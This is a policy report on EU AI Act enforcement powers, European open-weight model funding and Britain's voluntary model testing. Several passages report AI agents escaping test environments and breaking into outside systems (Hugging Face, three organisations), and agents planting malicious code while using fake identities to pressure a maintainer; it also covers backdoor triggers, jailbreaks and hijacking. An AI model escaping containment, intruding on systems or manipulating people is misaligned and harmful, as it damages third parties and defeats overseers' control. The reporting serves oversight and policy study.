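Governments usually compare the drawbacks of an access rule with unrestricted access to American products, but access can also end for reasons unrelated to the rule, as it did in June 2026. Britain had no binding law on frontier models and the EU had the AI Act, yet both lost Fable 5 on the same evening and later regained it on the same day. Lighter regulation may persuade a company to launch a product sooner, but it did not protect Britain's access from the company's own government. The AI Act did not protect the EU's access either, because it lets officials inspect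 a model but does not oblige the provider to keep supplying it.

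## The EU's demands for information about American models and access to them

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, ask for its withdrawal and fine the provider. By early December it had sent requests for information to more than 30 companies but had announced no evaluation, withdrawal or fine. The only publicly named recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. President Trump was already accusing the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

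### From a request for documents to a fine

Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. Article 91 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask for the documents that providers must draw up under Articles 53 and 55, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

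If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026). The European Commission's *Article 92* allows access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and lets the Commission appoint outside experts to test the model.

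The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for a model's weights, for access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the means to inspect and change its state while they interact with it. They may ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests. With logging on, a provider that could read the evaluators' questions could train the model to pass the next round.

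According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask a provider to take steps to comply with the documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider may also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter. Anthropic's promises to Washington in June served a similar purpose.

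In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and sees a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers can be fined only for intentional or negligent violations, which include failing to answer a request for information. The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each step of the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

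### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties are general, so a voluntary Code of Practice describes in more detail how a provider can meet them. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. Signing may also reduce a fine, because Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account.

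Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI were on the first list of the Code's signatories in August 2025, along with the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

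Meta still had to follow the law after refusing to sign the Code, and its main American competitors accepted the terms it rejected. The Code must therefore have been tolerable for American developers, although some may have signed mainly to reduce conflict with the regulator.

More than 180 organisations have signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but signing it does not show whether they accept the rules for models.

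### The talks over GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that two of them responded differently in May. OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its new cybersecurity model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed the offer and named the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the AI Office and the Commission's digital department as possible users. He could not yet say who would get access or how they would keep it secure.

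The Commission had meanwhile held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos but had not discussed access in public. Regnier spoke of "good exchanges". When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access, he avoided the question, so it isn't clear that Anthropic had refused anything. At the time, the UK AI Security Institute was the only government body in Europe that had tested Mythos directly.

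On 7 July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In it, the Commission acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities and often decide who gets them through opaque processes. Sevenard and Cook (2026) quote the plan's warning in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* that without its own computing power, models and data, Europe would remain "a vulnerable user" of systems that others can switch off. They take this as an admission that writing rules for a technology does not give Europe control over it.

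The new powers solve only part of this problem. Article 92 allows access for checking compliance and investigating systemic risk. It does not entitle ENISA to use Mythos to search for flaws in a European power grid, the use that would help Europe most against attackers. European agencies still need an offer like OpenAI's or a contract to do that.

American export law could also hinder an evaluation. If Washington again treated a model as controlled technology, as it did in June, the provider might need an American licence before giving European officials access, and would face a European fine if it withheld access.

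### The requests of August and October

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, although some accounts give 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the earlier date. His firm represents model providers in dealings with the AI Office. A law firm's article on Mondaq gives the later date, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

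Some of the requests concerned safety and security. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received these questions, and that others had not because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

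The other requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers disclosed few details about their data or none.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient into thinking a reply was optional. According to Mondaq's article, a provider need not answer a simple request about an AI system under the AI Office's supervision, such as a developer's own chatbot, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. For models, Article 91 requires an answer whatever the letter's title. The Commission may be more patient in practice than the law requires, since Euractiv describes a repeat request as the step before a fine.

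The October requests followed accidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In mid-July an autonomous agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026), both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, and officials left open whether they would follow up formally.

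According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each received two requests for information from the European Commission and replied on 24 November. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments.

| Date in 2026 | Subject | Recipients |
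|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Safety and security | Some developers of the most advanced models, not named |
| 24 August | Training data and copyright | More than 30 companies, not named |
| October | Agents that broke into outside systems | OpenAI and Anthropic |

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. Its sources were unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would be a formal step towards a possible fine, but would not mean that the Commission had found a breach, and it could still close the case without imposing a fine.

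### Whether the Act covers models under test

The companies could argue that the AI Act does not cover what happened, because the agents escaped during testing. Article 2(6) excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but a commercial developer would find it hard to use that exclusion for a model it intends to sell. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, is more helpful to the companies. According to the text quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for "research, development and prototyping activities" before they go on the market.

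Article 2(8) helps the companies more, because it is part of the binding text and excludes research, testing and development before a model's release. The Act still applies to testing in real-world conditions. The agents reached real systems, but by accident, so it's uncertain whether this would count as real-world testing.

The Commission's best argument rests on Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that may come from developing, selling or using a model. The duty to address development risks would mean little if it began only at release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also tells providers to notify the Commission when they are developing such a model. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

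The companies' arguments are strongest for an internal model that no European customer has ever used. If a model was already on sale in the EU when the developer ran the test, the exclusions for work before release would not apply. If the developer released the model there after the test, Recital 97 states that it must then comply, and the Commission could ask whether the risk assessment took the escape into account.

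The companies might also have a defence based on timing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. It would have an easier case if it could show that a company kept using an inadequate risk assessment after that date.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release, so whether the Commission has that power depends on how the courts resolve the same dispute. If the courts accepted the companies' reading, the AI Office could examine a model only once customers were using it, which would be too late to prevent accidents like those of July.

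### The cost of a fine and of an investigation

The maximum fine for a model provider follows a simple rule:

maximum fine = 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies.

| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
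|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €15 million | 150% |
| €50 million | €15 million | 30% |
| €300 million | €15 million | 5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €50 billion | €1.5 billion | 3% |

Small firms have no lower cap on these fines, which fall under Article 101. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that small and medium-sized enterprises pay the lower of the two amounts, but this rule is in Article 99, which covers other breaches of the Act. It applies to firms with fewer than 250 employees and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces both articles, and Article 101 contains no similar rule.

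A company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000 for breaking the Act's labelling rules and up to €15 million, 50 times as much, for breaking its rules for model providers. In 2026, the Omnibus gave small mid-caps the lower cap for most Article 99 fines but made no such change to Article 101.

The Commission is unlikely to fine a start-up more than its annual revenue, because fines must be proportionate and the Court can reduce them. Still, when a small developer asks its lawyers or investors about the risk, they will cite the legal maximum. The fixed amount is more likely to determine that maximum for European developers, because they are generally smaller than the leading American ones.

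The rule also favours fast-growing companies because it bases the fine on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover has tripled since then, the 3% maximum equals only 1% of its current turnover. The largest American developers have been growing quickly, so their maximum fine would be less than 3% of their current turnover.

A provider that complies pays no fine but must still answer requests for information. Mätzler writes that the August letters were less simple than their title suggested, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Like any fixed cost, this work weighs more on a small developer. The companies that received the copyright questions could have avoided at least some of this work by publishing the summary the law already required.

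European companies that build on other firms' models can complain to the AI Office if a provider withholds information it owes them, and the Commission has set up a reporting channel for this. A bank or software firm may therefore get documents it could not obtain by negotiating with a much larger supplier.

Withdrawal would hurt those companies most. If the Commission removed an American model from the market, its European users would lose the service, as they did in June, while the provider would keep its customers elsewhere. The Commission therefore has good reason to prefer fines or binding commitments. Providers know this, so the threat of withdrawal is less credible than it appears in the legal text, except in an emergency.

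### The charge of targeting American companies

The AI Act does not distinguish by nationality. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether inside or outside the Union. But a regulator can enforce a neutral law selectively, so which companies receive demands for information matters more than the law's wording.

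The only publicly confirmed recipients are two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. In August, Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had heard from the Commission, and none replied immediately. According to Boursorama, the Commission did not disclose the recipients' names or countries.

The copyright requests probably also went to companies outside the United States, since even Chinese and European developers of open models have to publish a training summary. More than 30 companies received requests, which would be a surprisingly large number if all were American. This is a guess based on the rules and the number of recipients, and the Commission could settle the question by publishing a count of recipients by country.

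Two American names are weak evidence of bias. If the Commission had picked two models at random from Stanford HAI's 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models of 2025, both would have been American about 39% of the time. The comparison is rough, since the Commission regulates companies rather than models and many notable models fall below the threshold for systemic risk. American developers probably make up a larger share above that threshold, which would make two American names even less surprising.

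The October requests also had a specific cause: OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their own models. The American complaint of unfair treatment would be much stronger if the Commission learned of a similar incident at Mistral or Alibaba and asked no questions.

Virkkunen's explanation for leaving out some developers in August could support either side. Sparing companies that already cooperate is sensible for an office with limited staff. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether those companies are European. If they are, the decision would look worse, because a developer in Paris may find it easier to stay in informal contact with Brussels than one in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

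The American complaint has some basis beyond the AI Act. Help Net Security reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X, another American company, in January 2026 because its Grok tool had produced sexualised images. But X owned the platform where the images appeared, and American companies own most of the large platforms that Europeans use. The same reply applies to AI models. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that sceptics of the EU's ambitions in the European Parliament note that most leading developers are outside Europe.

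### Signs of American pressure on enforcement

No public evidence shows that trade threats changed the Commission's timetable or its questions. The Commission's powers over models took effect on the planned date, and it used them three weeks later. In October it asked the two American companies about their accidents, even though the Trump administration was already hostile to European technology rules.

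Formal proceedings may be delayed until January, which could reflect the time needed to read technical answers from two developers rather than hesitation. The companies had replied only ten days before Bloomberg's report, and reading their answers could easily take longer than that. Bloomberg mentioned the risk of tension with the United States but did not report that it was the reason for a delay.

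Pressure would be hard to detect, because the Commission "may" open proceedings against a model provider but never has to. During the Omnibus talks, member governments weakened a similar provision in a draft on the AI Office's powers. An earlier version would have required the office to start proceedings on reasonable suspicion, while the later one only allowed it to, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*. Governments can want this flexibility for ordinary reasons, such as letting a small office choose its cases, but it also means the Commission could drop a case for diplomatic reasons without breaking any rule.

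## Open weights as a condition of public computing power

The European Commission may ask a provider for a model's weights to test it, but the AI Act gives it no power to make the provider publish them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reviews how the EU, the United States, China and Britain treat open-weight models and describes no general duty to publish. Japan, South Korea and Australia have no known law of this kind either. Governments that want open models have used incentives instead. The AI Act waives some paperwork for developers who publish, and since 2026 the EU has offered a developer time on public supercomputers in return for open weights.

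### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge on 13 February 2026 with EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers. According to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026), a single winner would train a model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and designed to outperform the best existing systems. The prize was up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year.

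Only companies established in the EU and under EU control could lead a bid. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) adds that applicants needed a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters and expertise in all official EU languages. American developers therefore could not win the computing time and were not bound by its terms.

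Those terms included open weights and a published architecture. They were stricter than the terms of an earlier EU competition for models of at least 30 billion parameters. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, winners of that competition could either release their models for non-commercial use only or withhold them and publish their research findings.

On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Domyn, formerly iGenius, sells models that banks, governments and manufacturers run on their own machines. Its main partner is Fraunhofer, the German research organisation. Domyn had already built models of 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi, so the rule on EU control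 did not exclude foreign money.

The label "open-source" does not settle how open the model will be. Marchandon reports in *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year* that Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised a "fully open-source and reproducible" model that companies and governments could run at no cost. Besides the weights and architecture, reproducing a model requires the training data and code, which OpenEuroLLM, another European project, has promised to publish. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* noted after the award that neither EUROPA's licence nor its policy on training data was public. A manufacturer that wants to adapt the model needs a licence for commercial use more than it needs the data, while a researcher looking for copyrighted books or hidden flaws needs the data.

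The model should have about 500 billion parameters, according to 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026). Domyn had begun training by late October and planned to present the model in June 2027, according to Portfolio's *Bármikor lekapcsolhatják Európát az Egyesült Államok gigacégei* (2026).

### How much computing the prize provides

EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the supercomputer network, counted 30,324 graphics chips in operation in January 2026 and another 27,104 Nvidia GH200 chips about to arrive. The winner's 2.5% share of the combined total would be roughly 1,440 chips, which is easier to compare with a training run than a percentage.

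The chips differ in speed. At the 16-bit precision common in training, a GH200 or H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Most of the older ones manage little more than a third of that. Weighting the chips by type, with the help of a table in *European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, gives a peak of about 40 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for the whole network, so the prize is worth about 10¹⁸. Large training runs lose much of the peak to communication between chips and other delays. If EUROPA achieves 40% of it for a full year:

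10¹⁸ operations per second × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At efficiencies between 30% and 50%, the result would range from 0.9 to 1.6 × 10²⁵. The prize would be larger if the Commission counted machines that arrive during the year. In its slides, EU Space (2026) lists 15 new AI supercomputers and expects European AI computing capacity to increase fivefold.

The table compares the estimate with known training runs. The GPT-4 and Grok 4 figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the Llama figure is Meta's own. The DeepSeek-V3 figure comes from applying the usual rule of thumb for training compute to its developer's published numbers.

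| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Compared with the EuroHPC prize |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024, open weights) | 0.33 × 10²⁵ | a quarter |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024, open weights) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 50 × 10²⁵ | about 40 times |

The prize is therefore enough to train a very large open model, but with a fraction of the computing power that American developers were already using in 2025. The minimum of 400 billion parameters doesn't reflect this difference, because it measures a model's size, not how long it was trained. If EUROPA's model activated 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token and learned from 13 trillion tokens, the number Domyn used for its small Edge model, the run would take 0.39 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than a third of the prize, and would leave the rest for experiments and later training.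 If Domyn put the whole prize into one model, that model would probably cross the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk and lose the open-source exemption.

The prize equals roughly 1,000 H100 chips running for a year, or 8.9 million chip-hours. It may be one of the EU's largest allocations of AI computing, as Domyn said, but EuroHPC gave a one-year language model project nearly as much in 2024. That project received 8.8 million hours on H100 chips, according to Fraunhofer IAIS (2024), an institute that is now part of EUROPA. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents each, according to the think tank interface, about a hundred times what the prize provides.

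aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, claims that no European private company has matched the capacity behind the prize. But the same article says that Mistral is financing a data centre with 13,800 Nvidia chips, more than nine times EUROPA's share. Domyn may not depend on public machines either. Clubic reports that it can use a cluster of 5,760 Blackwell chips, each more than twice as fast as an H100. A tenth of that cluster would more than double the computing power from the prize. In June, however, Domyn (2026) described a supercomputer it was developing with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates as still under construction, so EUROPA may not be able to use all of those chips.

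Sharka argues that Europe already has enough capacity to train a frontier model, and that serving one to hundreds of millions of people is the harder task (Domyn, *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race*, 2026). The DeepSeek comparison supports his claim about training capacity for a strong open model, but not for one that outperforms the best closed systems. If the weights are open, users can supply much of the serving capacity.

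### South Korea's tournament

South Korea also offers public computing power for large models, but it started with five teams and planned to eliminate some at each stage. Its science ministry chose the teams in August 2025, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. The programme offered them graphics chips, data and help with recruiting. The ministry wanted the domestic models to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign ones, and expected other Korean firms to build on the domestic models.

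In January 2026 the ministry dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. NC AI's overall score was too low. Naver Cloud had used a component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which the ministry considered incompatible with an independently developed model. A month later the ministry added a new team, Motif Technologies, to the three that remained.

All five original teams put weights from the first round on Hugging Face, so Korean companies could still use the models of the two that lost. SK Telecom released its 519-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while LG wrote its own terms. Korea had an open model about the size of EUROPA's before the EU opened its competition.

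The Korean method duplicates more work, but the country can still use other teams' models if one team fails. The EU has only one winner, EUROPA, and aicentral points out that the EU's plan has no fallback if EUROPA fails to deliver. But EUROPA doesn't have to share its computing allocation with European competitors or train a new model every six months to survive the next round.

The Naver decision also shows that openness and independence can conflict. Reusing Qwen's public weights saved Naver work, as open models are meant to do, but the company lost its place in the competition because of it. A ministry would allow such reuse if it wanted useful products at the lowest price, but has reason to forbid it if it wants engineers who can train a model without foreign help.

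Germany's innovation agency SPRIND is trying a third approach, offering €125 million in cash for up to three new laboratories. It tells them to look for the next type of AI instead of trying to catch up with OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*.

### Proposals for wider release

In 2025 ECFR's *Back to the future* proposed reserving a substantial part of the EU's AI factories and gigafactories for training open models, and hosting those models for free. This would extend the Grand Challenge's condition to far more public computing power. Start-ups that wanted to sell a closed model would have to compete for the rest or pay for private capacity.

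A more demanding proposal would apply to closed models too. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, want every laboratory that releases a frontier model to publish a small "analog" of it within one to three months. The analog would have 0.5 to 5% as many parameters, use the same training data, and learn from the larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anyone could use it to look for safety problems and test remedies. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that a version with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000 to make and host, roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget.

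Their case depends on whether a remedy found in a small model works in a large one. In one experiment they cite, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and computed an adjustment to its internal activity that stopped the unwanted behaviour. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. This is encouraging, but the largest of these models was only six times the size of the smallest. A closed model with 2 trillion parameters could be 200 times the size of the smallest analog the rule would allow.

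The proposal offers little protection to an allied government worried about another American cut-off. Its supporters say it would cost developers little because the analog would be too weak to replace the commercial product. For the same reason, a hospital or bank that lost the main model could not fall back on the analog.

Özcan and colleagues would base how widely a developer may share a model on the evidence about its safety. Some developers already use staged release. Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has published a plan that starts with monitored access over the internet and ends with open weights if the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX. Such a system would not require any developer to publish its weights, and it would mainly burden those who already want to, because a closed developer can skip the final step.

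A safety test for open release could also conflict with a funding condition. If EUROPA's model failed the test, Domyn would have to withhold weights that it had promised in exchange for public computing time. A funder can avoid the conflict by deciding in advance what the developer must do in that case, for example by giving vetted European hospitals and companies access through a public host.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust liability when their researchers cooperate on security, provided the laboratories release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Just Security reports that it is too unclear for company lawyers to approve direct cooperation of this kind. A laboratory could decline the protection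 and remain closed, much as a European developer can decline EuroHPC's computing time.

Allied users would gain from this trade without giving anything in return. They could download American models with fewer political doubts than Chinese ones, though Washington could still restrict the next release. The think tank wants American technology to be the foundation for the rest of the world, so allied developers would face more competition from free American models.

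| Measure | Closed American laboratories | Mistral | State-backed entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing time for open weights | Excluded from the EU prize | Can decline and use its own chips | Must publish what they train |
| Small open analogs | Low direct cost, but outsiders can study the models | Same duty if its model counts as frontier | Little change if the full model is already open |
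| Release tiered by safety | No new duty while weights stay private | Tests before an open release | Tests, and a possible conflict with funding terms |
| Antitrust protection for open releases | Publish only if they want the protection | More free American competition | More free American competition |

### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for all these measures is stronger if open models are nearly as good as closed ones. According to Özcan and colleagues, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. The Manhattan Institute cites a newer finding from the UK AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

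The smaller gap helps a company that wants to translate documents or sort invoices, since a model as good as last winter's best is usually sufficient. It is less helpful to a power company defending itself against attackers who may have the newest model. A gap in months also doesn't measure how much models improved in that time. When progress is fast, a five-month delay can mean a larger difference in ability than a one-year delay did before.

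Open models may also keep up partly by copying closed ones. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of using Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3, according to the Manhattan Institute. If American laboratories learned to prevent this kind of copying, known as distillation, the gap between open and closed models might widen again. Allied governments that rely on open models would then lose some of the insurance those models provide.

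### What Chinese open models offer allied users

EUROPA will compete with Chinese open models before it competes with the best closed ones. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, models from Chinese laboratories accounted for more than 45% of weekly traffic by April 2026. Neither figure separates allied users from others, and a download does not mean a company relies on the model.

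Open-weight models are attractive mainly because of their price. Any company with servers can host one, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Many also have permissive licences. Among open models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese ones use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American ones. A German machine maker can adapt a model with such a licence to its own manuals without sending them abroad or asking the developer's permission.

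Open models can also be more dependable in an emergency. During the July attack on Hugging Face, the safeguards on frontier models blocked the security team's requests for help analysing the intrusion. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model it ran on its own servers.

Chinese open-weight models carry considerable risks, and running them locally removes only some of them. Local use keeps data away from Chinese servers, and Italy and Czechia have restricted remote use of DeepSeek while allowing local copies. But it doesn't correct weaknesses in the model itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaking techniques, compared with 8% for American models. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more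 likely to be hijacked than those built on American models.

Political bias can affect ordinary work as well. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned subjects such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, even when they were irrelevant to the task. Users can test for a known problem like this, but they are much less likely to find a deliberate hidden trigger. However, the Manhattan Institute says there is no public evidence that a state has planted one in a Chinese model.

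The Manhattan Institute suggests that weak resistance to misuse may be a deliberate Chinese choice. The test results don't show that, since a developer that did little safety training could get the same results. They also show that open weights aren't what makes agents easy to hijack, because OpenAI's open model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model in the same study.

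This gives EUROPA a possible market even if Chinese models score higher on general tests. A hospital or ministry might accept a somewhat weaker model if it worked well in Maltese or Lithuanian, had documented training data and came from a developer subject to European courts. A software company with no sensitive data would have less reason to accept a weaker model.

### Objections to compulsory or subsidised release

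Safety is the most serious objection to requiring open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that once weights are published, a developer cannot recall them, update their safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Özcan and colleagues add that users can accidentally weaken safeguards when they retrain a model for a harmless purpose. Licences are a poor substitute for control over the weights, and researchers have alleged that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite terms that forbade it.

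Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. In August 2026 Microsoft (2026) published a letter arguing that security teams need abilities comparable to attackers', and that a few closed models create single points of failure. The Hugging Face incident supports the first claim. But a defender has to repair many systems, while an attacker may need only one unrepaired system, so equal access to a model may not help both equally.

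Both sides have money at stake. Closed developers benefit if regulators make open release harder, which is why the Trump adviser David Sacks warns of regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up protecting the largest companies. Microsoft rents out the machines customers use to run open models, so it can profit from models it did not train. The two sides also agree in part. Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia both opposed blanket bans on open weights in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

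A funder should consider how much danger one more open model adds. If EUROPA's model is no more capable than Chinese models that anyone can already download, withholding it would protect almost nobody. Releasing it would add more danger if it had a dangerous ability that no other open model has. The funder should therefore test it with its safeguards removed, as an attacker would use it. Tech Policy Press describes a Chinese open model, stripped of its safeguards, that answered a request for help with making poliovirus. Such an answer may not contain a workable method, so evaluators also have to check how much it would help someone.

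The economic objection is that developers who release their weights give up exclusive income. At an assumed price of €2.50 per chip-hour, the EuroHPC prize would be worth about €22 million. A company that expected to earn more than that by keeping its weights private would have little financial reason to apply. The condition therefore appeals mainly to developers who would lose little income by releasing their weights, either because their models are weaker or because they make their money elsewhere.

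Domyn fits the second description. It can give away a general model and charge banks for installing, adapting and maintaining it. Mistral could do this too, but it would lose more, since it also sells access to its own models and would have to match the price of every other host. Compulsory release would affect American laboratories in the same way, but on a much larger scale. Defenders of the funding condition can answer that taxpayers have already paid for part of the training and that nobody has to accept the money. That is true of EuroHPC's prize but not of a general obligation, under which a developer would lose income from a model it had financed itself. A delay before publication would reduce the loss, but users would get an older model.

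Sharka says that Europe's real limits are too little capital and executives who prefer established Silicon Valley suppliers. Open weights help a little to win over these executives, because a cautious buyer can test the model for free and keep it if Domyn fails. But they may make the shortage of capital worse, since investors will pay less for a company that cannot charge for exclusive use of its best-known product. Public purchases of installation and support would help with both problems without requiring the EU to close the model again.

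## Britain's reliance on voluntary access

Unlike the European Commission, the British government has no legal right to inspect AI models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on agreements with developers, nearly all of them American, and has tested many of the strongest models before their release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for these companies in 2024, but its government has not introduced a bill. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them.

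### What the institute receives and what developers gain

The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its budget is about £66 million a year, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*, and it employs over a hundred technical experts.

Developers give these experts more than customers get. The AI Security Institute says that Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A tester who knows how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing from the model's refusals. Anthropic has also said that government researchers received its systems at several stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

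The institute tests some model versions that are not on sale. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a test of such versions of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. An inspector with only the commercial versions might have missed this behaviour.

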